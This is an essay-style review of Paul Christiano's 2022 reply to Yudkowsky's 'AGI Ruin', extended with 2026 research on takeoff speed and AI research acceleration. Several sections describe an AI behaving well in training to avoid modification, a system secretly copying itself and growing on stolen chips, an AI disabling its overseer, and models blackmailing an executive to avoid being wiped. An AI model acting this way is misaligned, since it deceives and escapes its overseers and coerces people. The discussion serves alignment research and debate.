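# Paul Christiano's "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer" (2022)

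## What Christiano was answering, and what he agreed with

*Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* is a forum post of 19 June 2022 in which the American researcher Paul Christiano listed 19 agreements and 27 disagreements with Eliezer Yudkowsky about the danger from advanced AI. Both men work on AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend, including when the system is powerful and nobody supervises it. Christiano was responding to *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), a list of 43 numbered points that Yudkowsky had posted on the forum LessWrong on 5 June. Most of the points were reasons to expect that AI will kill everyone.

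Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit in Berkeley, California, and was a research fellow there in 2022. By his own count, he had spent twenty-one years working on AI risk. He had also started LessWrong, where much of the argument about it takes place.

Christiano came to AI alignment from theoretical computer science. At OpenAI, between 2017 and 2021, he led the team that worked on aligning language models and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people judge an AI's outputs and training pushes the system towards the ones they prefer. In 2021 he founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for alignment methods that would keep working however large AI systems become. The center's *ARC is hiring!*, from early 2022, lists only two research staff, Christiano and Mark Xu.

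### Yudkowsky's list

The "AGI" in Yudkowsky's title stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do roughly the whole range of intellectual work that people do. In *AGI Ruin* he set a low bar for success and would have accepted a powerful AGI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought alignment was possible in principle, and guessed that researchers with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could build a safe superintelligence in six months. He complained that nobody has that textbook and that researchers can't write one in the usual way, by trial and error.

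It is not available because of what Yudkowsky called the "first critical try", the first time anyone runs an AI able to overpower humanity. A failure of alignment at that point "kills everybody on Earth and then we don't get to try again". Yudkowsky granted that developers can experiment on weaker systems first and learn from them. But they cannot train a system by letting it do lethal things and penalising them. They have to train it at a level where a misaligned system could do no harm, and then rely on its good behaviour continuing at a level where it could. Yudkowsky expected much of that behaviour to break down. A more capable system has options that a weaker one lacked, and some problems, such as deliberate deception of the programmers, may not appear until the system is capable enough to succeed.

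Yudkowsky argued that staying with weak, safe systems would not work because other people would build dangerous ones. He supposed that two years after the leading developer could destroy the world, five more developers could do so too. Somebody would therefore have to use an aligned AI for a "pivotal act", one large action that stops everyone else from building a lethal AI. MIRI changed the phrase to "pivotal use" in a later edition of the list. His example was to "burn all GPUs", the chips on which AI runs, which he did not advocate and offered only as a rough gauge of the power required. He also wrote that "There are no pivotal weak acts", meaning that an AI able to do anything on that scale would already be dangerous. Its alignment would therefore still have to work on the first critical try.

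Yudkowsky's last points are about the state of the field. He wrote, "There's no plan," and said that a world that was going to survive would have had a written, public plan decades earlier.

### The form of the reply

Christiano wrote *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* "in the same rambling style" as Yudkowsky's post. The agreements run to a few sentences each, and the disagreements are mostly longer. They are followed by some remarks on Yudkowsky's way of arguing and a footnote with ten technical difficulties from ARC's own work. Christiano warns that the disagreements are "mostly stated without argument", and a reader who wants to know why he believes a given thing often has to look elsewhere or reconstruct the reason. One later reviewer, commenting under a copy of the post, thought that "just stating your beliefs" could still be a useful kind of post.

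The post is also hard to follow without Yudkowsky's list at hand. Christiano refers to points 11, 13, 35 and 41 by number but hardly restates them, and he attacks the idea of a pivotal act without defining it. Disagreement 15, for example, is about training AI on small safe tasks and then having it "build nanotechnology". This makes little sense without point 11, where Yudkowsky argues that because no developer can afford a million failed attempts at nanotechnology, both skill and alignment must generalise far beyond anything seen in training. The agreements have no cross-references, though most have a recognisable counterpart in the list.

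### The stakes and the speed

Christiano agreed with much of Yudkowsky's argument. He wrote that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, and he thought this much more likely than humanity destroying itself with some physical technology (agreement 1). He also thought people would have very little chance of keeping meaningful control over their future if very powerful unaligned systems were running on a server farm somewhere (agreement 11). But "a good chance" is far less than Yudkowsky's near-certainty, and this difference in confidence accounts for a large share of the 27 disagreements.

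He also accepted that the catastrophe might come as an abrupt coup with little opportunity for resistance, and he complained that people keep replacing this scenario with tamer ones that fit what they already believe (agreement 7). He thought robot armies might speed up a coup but would not be essential to it, since he put less than a year between a world where AI only does research and one with "killer robots everywhere". In a later lecture, in November 2026, he described an AI that recruits human allies and spreads confusion, so that an ordinary person cannot tell whether the AI or the government trying to shut it down is the problem (reported by Gibbs, 2026, in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

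Christiano also did not expect a clear warning, or "fire alarm", a term he borrowed from Yudkowsky. He thought that catastrophically risky systems could plausibly exist soon, and that there would probably be no strong consensus about them until they already posed a meaningful risk of extinction every year (agreement 2).

Christiano and Yudkowsky were closer on takeoff speed than their reputations suggest. Takeoff is the period between AI having large effects on the world and AI far surpassing humans, and Christiano was the best-known defender of a "slow" one. In agreement 8, he said that going from "large impact on the world" to an "unrecognizably transformed world" would take years rather than decades, with "a real chance that it's months", and that the wider intellectual world wildly overestimated how long it would take. In agreement 10, he said that AI would end up vastly superhuman and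 would probably meet no strong technological hurdle around the human level. He thought AI's share of intellectual work could go from a tiny minority to a large majority over a few years.

The word "slow" has misled people here, partly because of an older usage. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, records that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence*, used "slow" for a takeoff of decades or centuries, "moderate" for months or years and "fast" for minutes to days. Under Christiano's 2018 definition, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year, so even the "slow" case includes an unprecedented economic boom, and it would probably count as moderate on Bostrom's scale. Christiano's "slow" describes a climb without sudden jumps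 and doesn't specify when the climb begins.

The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, compared this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but still steep. In an earlier piece, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he reported that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. So the 2022 post is not a promise that superintelligence is decades away. In November 2026, Christiano told the interviewer Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that superintelligence had perhaps a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year if developers did not slow down.

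### Why training may not produce the intended goals

Three of the agreements, numbers 14 to 16, deal with how developers train AI systems. Gradient descent (often called "SGD", for stochastic gradient descent) adjusts a network step by step towards whatever scores better. In reinforcement learning, the score comes from a reward function, a procedure that turns what the system did into a number.

In agreement 14, Christiano said there is probably no physically implemented reward function that people would be happy for an arbitrarily smart AI to optimise as hard as possible. "Physically implemented" matters because, even if people care about a tidy house, the reward has to come from a sensor, a program or a human judge, and an AI can act on any of these.

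Suppose developers reward a household robot according to how tidy the living room looks to a camera at six o'clock. A clumsy robot can raise its score only by tidying. A cleverer one learns to push the mess behind the sofa. A very capable one could fix a photograph of a tidy room in front of the lens and then stop anybody from taking it down, because removing it would lower the score. Yudkowsky made the same point about a webcam, arguing that no known function of the picture guarantees that the world outside the picture is safe. Better cameras help for a while, but the robot is improving too. Christiano said in a parenthesis that he hoped for a reward function "that gets smarter in parallel with the agent". In the example, that would be an inspector who learns to look behind the sofa and at the lens before the robot works out how to exploit either.

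Agreement 15 describes a different failure, which could happen even with a perfect reward. Training an AI to maximise a reward does not in general produce an AI that is "motivated" by that reward, because gradient descent acts on behaviour, and many different motives can produce the same behaviour. A robot that tidies every day in training might be motivated by tidy rooms, high scores or its owner's approval, and the developers could not tell which from its behaviour during training. Yudkowsky's example was evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but produced people who use contraception.

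Christiano then argued that a sufficiently capable AI could work out that a bad score leads the developers to alter or replace it. Scoring well would then be a good way to keep its influence, whatever it wants to use that influence for. At that level of capability, a very wide range of motives, including ones hostile to the developers, would lead to excellent behaviour in training. This is the theoretical case for expecting deceptive behaviour, in which an AI acts aligned because somebody is training or testing it. Such deception requires an AI that can recognise its situation, and AI systems now can. According to Gibbs, Christiano said in the 2026 lectures that they can notice a test and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator is looking for. But an AI can do this without having a longer-term aim to protect, which the theoretical case also requires.

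In agreement 16, Christiano expected training to produce knowledge more reliably than kindness. Training steadily corrects an AI's wrong predictions about the world, but it gives no such steady correction to a disposition such as "generally being nice", and mistakes in the training data actively work against that disposition. For example, the robot described earlier might be scored by a human rater who sometimes overlooks clutter behind the sofa. A robot that models what the rater will notice does as well on most days as one with an honest habit of tidying, and better on days when the rater slips. Gradient descent therefore favours the modelling, and the robot learns accurately how people give scores instead of learning the habit they were trying to reward. Christiano thought that training an AI to copy examples of kind behaviour would not avoid this problem, because the AI would still be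 more likely, eventually, to learn the physical process that produced the examples.

One commenter who agreed with nearly all of *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* did not accept this. They wanted to know how a particular system had been trained before guessing whether it would learn to predict consequences or learn "just being nice", and expected to stay unsure even then. That seems fair, because Christiano identifies a pressure and its direction but not its strength at a given level of ability. A habit of niceness might develop first and persist for quite some time.

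The other technical agreements are about how research gets done. Christiano wrote that humanity normally solves technical problems by learning from its failures, but that companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so no one will be forced to solve it until it is too late. He therefore thought some of the highest-level questions would depend unusually heavily on careful reasoning (agreement 9). He still expected experiments to teach researchers a great deal before the first critical try, and Yudkowsky disagrees with him about this.

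He also agreed that no existing plan had a particularly high probability of working without a lot of revision, and he would have liked at least one that looked workable on paper (agreement 18). This is milder than Yudkowsky's "There's no plan", and later in the post he denied that surviving worlds have the sort of plan Yudkowsky was asking for. He agreed that scientists usually choose problems just within reach, while alignment researchers chose theirs because it matters, and nobody has made sure that it is solvable (agreement 19).

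### Institutions, and the temptation to assume an easy world

Christiano had little faith that society would make up for any of this. Even if there were a consensus about the risk, he saw a good chance that the response would be totally unproductive, and he called it wishful thinking to answer a story of doom with "we wouldn't let that happen" (agreement 3). In 2019 he had given humanity even odds of rising to a novel challenge with very large stakes, but COVID lowered his confidence (agreement 13). A policy of not building powerful AI would need geopolitical coordination of a kind that has often failed even when the stakes were clearer and the temptation to cheat was weaker (agreement 12). Yudkowsky had gone further, arguing that even if all the powerful actors held back, this would only delay the deadline unless both hardware and software progress stopped worldwide.

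Christiano also saw strong social and political pressure pulling public attention toward how AI shifts power in existing conflicts (agreement 5). When people do think about accidents, he wrote, they turn to risks that sound less like science fiction. He considered those risks much less likely to be existential and sometimes less plausible too (agreement 6). He also thought that many projects meant to help with alignment make no progress on the key difficulties because researchers tend to choose tractable problems, and that relatively few people were working effectively on the problems that matter most for survival (agreement 4). Yudkowsky was harsher, and thought a billion dollars in funding for the field would produce mostly noise.

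Agreement 17 advises people who think the situation is hopeless to "maximize log odds of success" rather than pick one lucky assumption under which alignment turns out easy and work as if it were true. Christiano argued that even if alignment does turn out to be easy, they will probably have guessed wrong about why. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and on a logarithmic scale every doubling of the odds counts the same. Going from a 1% to a 2% chance is worth about as much as going from 50% to 67%. This measure gives pessimists a reason to make modest improvements that would help in many possible worlds, without having to pretend that alignment is easy.

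The same commenter objected here too, and thought it perfectly reasonable to concentrate on some set of easier worlds and make sure those survive. Christiano's own view was not far from this. He allowed for luck when he estimated humanity's chances, though not when he chose what to work on. In disagreement 21 he wrote that his research dealt with cases where almost everything goes wrong, but that "a lot of survival probability" comes from easier worlds.

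## Takeoff speed and the need for a pivotal act

In Yudkowsky's usual illustration of how an AI could kill everyone, the system emails DNA sequences to firms that make proteins to order. It then bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know an AI is involved to mix the proteins in a beaker. The mixture forms a microscopic factory, which builds machines that copy themselves using sunlight and air. These machines spread around the world, hide in people's bloodstreams and strike on a timer. In MIRI's edition of the list, Yudkowsky offers this as a lower bound on what a sufficiently intelligent system could do.

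Christiano agreed that people would lose to such a system, but thought it very unlikely that they would meet it in a world like today's (disagreement 2). Weaker systems would come first, and they would either kill people in more boring ways or push human research far ahead. One commenter on *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* argued that the AI to worry about is the first one able to disempower humanity, and that it would either be much less impressive than Yudkowsky's nanotechnologist or face aligned systems nearly as capable as itself. Another commenter worried that the last system before the dangerous one may not look like a warning, because nobody knows which ability will turn out to matter and particular abilities sometimes improve suddenly.

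When Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about takeoff in September 2021, Yudkowsky granted that a slightly weaker AI would always come first but denied that its effects would be only slightly smaller. He pointed out that the first nuclear pile in Chicago was almost critical an hour before it went critical, and that earlier nuclear systems had produced little net power. His more worrying example was an AI that hides what its actions mean from its operators. If it can hide only 95%, it has good reason to do nothing, because they would catch it, but a small improvement that lets it hide everything gives it good reason to strike.

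Christiano thought training would make it hard for an AI to lie in wait (disagreement 3). Developers constantly train AI systems to do impressive things, and gradient descent works against any system that holds back. So before anyone has an AI that can develop nanotechnology, they will have seen one do something slightly less impressive. This is a good argument that an AI would struggle to hide its abilities, but it is weaker when applied to hidden intentions. An AI can show every skill it has while waiting for its chance, and Christiano's own agreement 15 describes an AI that performs well in training for this kind of strategic reason.

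A critical review of the post found a gap even where abilities are concerned. If developers train an AI in a field with plenty of data, such as programming, and then use it in a field with very little, the AI could fail in the second field on purpose, because almost no training there would correct it.

Abilities are very uneven across such fields. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measured AI models by their "time horizon". This is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models were still improving exponentially on tasks with checkable answers. They did less well on tasks that required judgement. METR's staff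 considered none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is probably because reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, but an AI that preferred to seem bad at judging research would also get a low score.

### Chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky's main evidence for sharp jumps is the evolution of human intelligence, the only known case of general intelligence appearing. In the 2021 debate he said that chimpanzees have at least 95% of human "brain tech" but far less than 10% of human impact on the environment. Adding fairly few genes produced a creature that could eventually build nuclear plants, even though natural selection had shaped its brain for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans. He inferred that some small changes to a mind make it capable in many fields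 at once, and that AI developers could stumble on such a change.

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky drew a warning about alignment from human history. Humans kept serving evolution's "goal" of leaving descendants even after they took up farming, some 40,000 years into what he counts as a 50,000-year takeoff. They stopped later, when contraception and much other technology arrived in one burst. He expected that a sharp gain in AI capability would break many safety properties at about the same time.

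Christiano replied that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, and that qualities nobody is selecting for can change abruptly. AI developers constantly select for usefulness, so he expected it to improve smoothly. In disagreement 10 he called Yudkowsky's position probably wrong and clearly overconfident, and found hard thresholds even less plausible than a fast takeoff. Yudkowsky considered Christiano's reply about evolution an argument from ignorance, because it shows that AI need not follow the path of human evolution and then assumes that AI's path will be smooth.

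Brain measurements weaken Yudkowsky's inference somewhat. *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress* discusses evidence that primates gained better "hardware" rather than better "software". Brain mass rises with the number of neurons to the power 1.6 in rodents and about 1.1 in primates, so to have ten times the neurons, a rodent lineage would need a brain about 40 times heavier and a primate lineage one only about 13 times heavier. If humans are clever largely because their brains could hold more neurons, the nearest equivalent in AI is a bigger model, which developers build in steps and can test as they go. How steeply ability rises with each step is still an open question.

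AI has also advanced in sudden leaps. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, point out that within about a year Go programs went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. A defender of Christiano would say that few people were working on Go, and that jumps become rarer once a large industry has made the easy gains. This supports his case for today's language models, but it depends on what counts as one field, and small startups still overtake rich companies in crowded industries.

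### Self-improvement by degrees

Yudkowsky sketched one way that AI self-improvement could accelerate out of control. A company has an AI helping on a dozen internal projects and has the next version work on its own design. The result is better at designing AI, so the company gives it ten times the computing power. A few rounds later, a system works out that it should hide from its makers, secretly builds a copy of itself elsewhere on the internet, and reaches superintelligence on stolen chips.

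Christiano denied that "smart enough to improve itself" is a crucial threshold (disagreement 4). He expected AI systems to do research much as people do, get better at it gradually, and make superhuman contributions to other fields before their self-improvement became extremely fast. Christiano agreed with a commenter who pointed out that people cannot enlarge their own skulls, while AI developers can redesign an AI quickly. Judging by how quickly humans improve AI, he expected further improvements to take "months or years, most likely years".

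The critical review expressed this disagreement mathematically. Christiano had earlier modelled AI progress with the equation dx/dt = x², where x is ability and t is time. Doubling ability makes progress four times as fast. If x starts at 0.1 and t is in years, the solution is x = 1/(10 − t). Ability takes 5 years to double, then 2.5 years, then 1.25, and it grows without limit as t approaches 10. The curve is smooth up to that point, but unlike exponential growth, it goes to infinity in a finite time. Physical limits would stop real progress short of infinity, so in practice the model describes progress that becomes extremely fast.

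The reviewer objected that there may be two such curves, one for AI that helps with research in mundane ways, such as a tool for programmers, and one for AI designed to be as good as possible at improving itself. Actual progress follows whichever curve is higher, and the second starts out lower, so at first it makes no difference.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the second curve is 1/(50 − 10t), which starts at 0.02 and obeys dx/dt = 10x². It overtakes the first at t ≈ 4.4, when both equal 0.18. Ability does not jump at that point, but it starts growing ten times as fast, at about 0.3 a year instead of 0.03, and the explosion comes at t = 5 instead of t = 10. A forecaster at the crossover who had fitted the first curve perfectly would expect the explosion in five and a half years, when it was little more than half a year away.

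The example also poses a problem for Christiano's test of a slow takeoff, which is a four-year doubling of world output before the first one-year doubling. If the curves measured output, the first curve alone would pass easily, because output would double between years 2 and 6 and the first one-year doubling would not begin until year 8. With both curves, the four-year doubling would not finish until about year 4.5, after the one-year doubling had begun at about year 3.7. A smooth start therefore guarantees much less warning than the word "slow" suggests.

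The reviewer had theoretical reasons to expect a second curve but offered no measurements. AI progress has had at least one bend of roughly this shape. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration in several measures around the release of reasoning models in 2024, but cautioned that it may not extend beyond fields such as programming and mathematics. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, estimated that time horizons were growing tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, which is about twice the slope on a logarithmic scale. It forecast a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Newsroom America reported that METR's updated plot in November still showed exponential growth, though growth can stay exponential at a lower rate. The bend seems to have come from a new training method, not from an AI specially built to improve itself.

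### What the research speed-up looks like in 2026

AI now measurably speeds up AI research. In the pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using one of two Anthropic models assigned at random. Those with the newer Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8x speed-up.

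Evidence from inside Anthropic points to a similar figure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises an investigation in which METR had unusual access to the company's data. Abilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own research work probably accounted for most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the investigators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

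People still do an important part of the work. METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for employees.

This is close to what Christiano described in disagreement 4. AI is speeding up AI research well before it can take over that research, and nobody can point to the day self-improvement began. AI has also already made large contributions in other fields. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano cited hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced in about a month. But gradual progress was not easy to predict. According to Mowshowitz,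 the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop through which the process could feed on itself. More capable AI supplies more research labour, which makes research more productive, which in turn makes AI more capable. In the equation dx/dt = xᵖ, where x is ability, the exponent p represents the strength of this loop. Ability explodes in finite time if p is above 1 and grows exponentially if p equals 1. Davidson became much more confident that full automation will come soon, but only moderately more confident that an explosion will follow. A twofold speed-up rules out the view that a shortage of computing power stops extra labour from helping at all, but the shortage could still limit progress later.

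In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) judged that the loop might be strong enough. He wrote in September that the six months after full automation could bring more algorithmic progress than all the years since the Transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models. That would be over nine years of progress at about eighteen times the average pace, and he believed it would produce superintelligence.

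The forecast is consistent with Christiano's 2022 picture of self-improvement, since increasingly capable AI researchers are still doing research. It fits poorly with his "most likely years" and his claim to be forecasting a slow takeoff. World output is growing far too slowly to double in four years. If superintelligence arrived within a year or so, which he now considers quite possible, and quickly transformed the economy, output would double in one year with no four-year doubling before it, which is a fast takeoff by his own 2018 test. Yudkowsky had predicted in 2021 that the four-year doubling would never happen and that growth would stay at about 5% a year until everyone was dead.

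### Training at every step

Christiano's picture of smooth progress also supported his claim, against Yudkowsky, that alignment doesn't have to survive one drastic leap from low to high intelligence. He argued that no foreseeable way of building AI requires such a leap (disagreement 9). Developers keep training as intelligence gradually rises, so each version has to cope with only a little more than the last. The household robot would get a series of small upgrades, with a round of inspections after each.

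A commenter accepted all of this but argued that the change that matters is from cooperation to betrayal. An AI that means to betray people will do so only when it is confident of winning, so developers never get an example of real betrayal to train against. This is Yudkowsky's point about concealment again, and it directly challenges disagreement 9. Continuous training prepares an AI for being slightly cleverer, but not for its first real opportunity to take over. Christiano answers that researchers can study deception in weaker systems beforehand, though whether they can is a question about experiments more than about takeoff.

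Someone also has to check each version that continuous training produces. At eighteen times the usual pace, a year of changes would arrive in about three weeks. Christiano concedes much of this in his 2026 statement, since he expects an intelligence explosion to make alignment technically harder while the stakes rise quickly.

### Lowering the risk without a pivotal act

Yudkowsky wanted a pivotal act because a careful developer's restraint does not stop a careless one. Christiano thought aligned AIs could reduce the danger without any single decisive act (disagreement 5). They could speed up alignment research, demonstrate convincingly that unaligned AI is dangerous, and consume the "free energy", his term for the easy gains in resources and power that an unaligned AI would need to grow explosively. For example, an escaped AI might spread by breaking into poorly secured computers, but it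 could break into far fewer if aligned AIs had already found and fixed the weaknesses.

Yudkowsky had little faith in demonstrations. In the 2021 debate he imagined operators who see the warning signs and back off, after which somebody else goes ahead and destroys the world. The free-energy idea met a more detailed objection from a commenter, who gave three kinds of case in which aligned AIs would leave the gains untouched:

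- People may not trust their AI enough. They might refuse to let it secure their nuclear weapons, hack an enemy's or improve itself without limit, and an AI that had escaped control would ask nobody.
- Laws and norms may forbid the defence. The only protection against self-replicating machines might be other self-replicating machines, which would harm wildlife and cross national borders.
- The attacker may want something that no human wants, such as an atmosphere without oxygen. Defenders then have to prevent an act instead of getting there first, and wrecking a power grid may be much easier than protecting one.

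The objection about trust has held up only in part. Companies have been quite willing to let AI work on improving AI, so they are already consuming that part of the free energy, whether or not their systems are aligned. The other two objections look stronger. An unaligned AI can choose whichever attack is hardest to defend against, and no amount of economic growth by aligned AIs removes that advantage. Christiano's argument works only if the defenders are well ahead in general or governments permit some drastic defences. The critical review suggested the term "AI defense system" instead of "pivotal act", which keeps Yudkowsky's question of what will stop the next dangerous AI without assuming that the answer is one dramatic strike.

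Christiano's other objection was political (disagreement 6). Many of Yudkowsky's examples of pivotal acts require an AI company to gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning overwhelming hard power, and use it to enforce a limited policy, such as restricting powerful computers. But the same power would let the company impose anything else on every state. Governments would correctly see this as a threat to their existence, and Christiano thought Yudkowsky greatly underestimated how strongly they would respond. Building the necessary AI would also probably destroy the world, so Christiano argued that preferring this route to ordinary policy work requires extreme confidence that ordinary policy will fail. He did not think Yudkowsky knew enough about government to justify that confidence.

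Yudkowsky was confident in 2021 that governments would not prepare for AI, coordinate around it or otherwise deal with it competently, a prediction recorded in MIRI's index of that year's conversations. By 2025 he had co-authored *The Problem* with Bensinger and others. *The Problem* says that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert catastrophe. Yudkowsky has moved towards Christiano's position on whether to seize power or persuade governments.

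Christiano has also moved towards stopping. His September statement calls for domestic and international coordination, and in November he told Patel that AI companies should pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets. According to Constantin, his reasons were that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently gained enough access to both OpenAI and Anthropic to take most of their algorithmic work, and that if a company slowed down for safety during an intelligence explosion, a rival state could steal the models or methods and race ahead. He thought that fixing security would take months at least, and possibly six to twelve.

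This reasoning has much in common with Yudkowsky's. He supposed that other developers would catch up with the leader in two years, and theft could cut that to almost nothing. Good security would give the leader time to stop without burning anyone's GPUs. The proposal is harder to reconcile with the idea of free energy, because somebody else could find any improvement that a careful company leaves undiscovered. However, Christiano's 2022 argument assumed that aligned AIs would consume the free energy. In 2026 he expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without more robust alignment. If he is right, racing to use up the free energy only brings the danger closer.

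Christiano admitted that few people share his view, but thought a pause reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to one. This would require far less agreement than the worldwide stop to hardware and software progress that Yudkowsky considered necessary, and it would provide correspondingly less time.

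## What experiments can teach, and how far AI can help

A pause is worth having only if researchers can learn something useful during it, and Christiano thought they could. In disagreement 1, he accepted that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but rejected the claim that experiments and failures before then can't teach them anything about alignment. He accused Yudkowsky of conflating the two claims.

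Christiano pointed to toy models of alignment failures, standards of interpretability that researchers could not yet meet, and theoretical questions they could not yet answer. These give researchers something to work on and some way to tell whether they are making progress. But nothing forces a company to do this work before it builds AGI, so he thought that having only one critical try made the institutional problem vastly harder but affected the scientific problem much less.

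Yudkowsky never quite made the second claim, but he doubted that lessons from weak systems would carry over to strong ones. According to MIRI's edition of his list, to solve a problem before it would normally appear, researchers have to foresee it, cause it in a weak system and find a solution that still works in a strong one. They have to do this for every problem that could be lethal. He expected that training an AI not to take a small, staged opportunity for takeover would produce a set of local fixes that would almost certainly break in a superintelligence.

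A commenter on *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* suggested, as a middle position, that even the best possible use of experiments might prevent only the really embarrassing failures, and that others nobody could have prepared for would still appear once dangerous systems were running. How bad this is depends on how common these unforeseen failures are and how long people have to live with dangerous systems before AI researchers solve alignment for them.

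### Studying deception early

Yudkowsky's main example of a late problem was deceptive behaviour. He supposed that about half of all alignment problems would first appear after deception did, when AI systems had already started to look more aligned than they are. Christiano replied that researchers can study deception in advance, and that these later problems make little difference to the overall odds (disagreement 16). Failing to solve deception would be fatal anyway, he argued, and solving it would let researchers see the other problems and work on them.

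This works only if researchers can tell whether they have succeeded. An AI that has become better at deceiving them could produce the same test results as one that has stopped.

Later in 2022 Christiano described an experiment in which researchers put an AI in a small, safe setting where an overseer corrects it whenever it cheats, but where a clever enough AI could disable the overseer. If weaker versions behaved well and a stronger one then disabled the overseer, with no failed attempts in between, the researchers would have seen an AI switch from cooperation to betrayal without anyone getting hurt. He thought that if deception turned out to be a real problem, there was a better than even chance that researchers could study it beforehand. The experiment would give very good warning of the problem but would not solve it.

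Anthropic has since run experiments that do look for cures. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied how AI models behave in fictional ethical dilemmas. In one of them, an AI learns from a company's emails that it is about to be wiped and that the man in charge is having an affair. Some models blackmailed him. The researchers gave an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, different kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over three such tests. (A token is a word or a piece of one.)

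| Extra training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI refusing similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of these | 85 million | about 1% |
| An AI advising a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Surprisingly, the training data in the last row worked as well as a set 28 times larger that closely resembled the test, even though the AI in that data faces no temptation and takes no action of its own. Much of the effect came from having Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit its "constitution", Anthropic's account of how Claude should think and behave. Without the rewriting, misbehaviour rose to 19%. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although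 the stories were not about blackmail.

These results favour Christiano on disagreement 1. The researchers reproduced a failure safely, compared explanations for it and found a remedy that worked in a fairly different situation. But one result favours Yudkowsky. Training on scenarios like the test improved the test score without reducing misbehaviour in separate audits, which is the sort of local fix he predicted. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on those scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without making it much rarer.

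The step from giving advice to resisting blackmail is also far smaller than the step from a harmless model to one that could take over. The researchers worked mainly with small and medium-sized models and have no systematic evidence about how the methods scale. A model may also behave better when it suspects a test, so even a score of zero is hard to interpret.

Christiano based his guess about how far good behaviour would carry over on animal breeding. He thought it a better analogy for AI training than natural selection, because breeders choose what to select for (disagreement 18). If breeders selected humans for friendliness and accepting correction, he expected those traits to hold at least across today's range of human behaviour. The critical review objected that the humans might learn to game the breeders' measures. It also objected that breeders could start from humans who are already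 friendly, whereas nobody has an aligned superhuman AI to start from.

### Looking inside the network

If an AI's behaviour is an unreliable guide to its intentions, researchers can try to read those intentions from its internal workings, an approach called interpretability. Yudkowsky had three objections to relying on it. First, nobody knew what was happening inside the "giant inscrutable matrices" of numbers that make up a network. Second, finding out that a medium-strength AI is planning to kill people would not show anyone how to build a strong one that isn't. Third, if developers train an AI to avoid setting off a detector of bad thoughts, they partly get better thoughts and partly get bad thoughts that the detector misses.

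Christiano agreed that the problem looks hard and that many people are too optimistic about it. But he thought Yudkowsky was far too confident for someone who knew little about the current state of the field (disagreement 14). He also complained more generally that Yudkowsky attacks one way of carrying out an idea and then gives up on the idea (disagreement 13). Future researchers can choose the details, so a good objection has to be one they are unlikely to get around as they learn more.

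The objection about the detector, for example, is a strong argument against using it in training. But developers could use it only for a final inspection, which would put far less pressure on the AI to evade it. Some pressure would remain, because developers who scrap every model that fails the inspection will eventually get one that passes by luck.

Christiano added that Yudkowsky readily assumes a future AI will find some way to cause trouble, but doesn't give future researchers the same credit for finding some way to prevent it. The comparison is a little unfair to Yudkowsky, because researchers have to commit to one version of their method, and a hostile AI then needs to find only one flaw in it. His objection about the medium-strength AI also still holds, since discovering bad intentions gives developers a reason to stop but not a way to fix anything.

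### Whether AI helps both kinds of research equally

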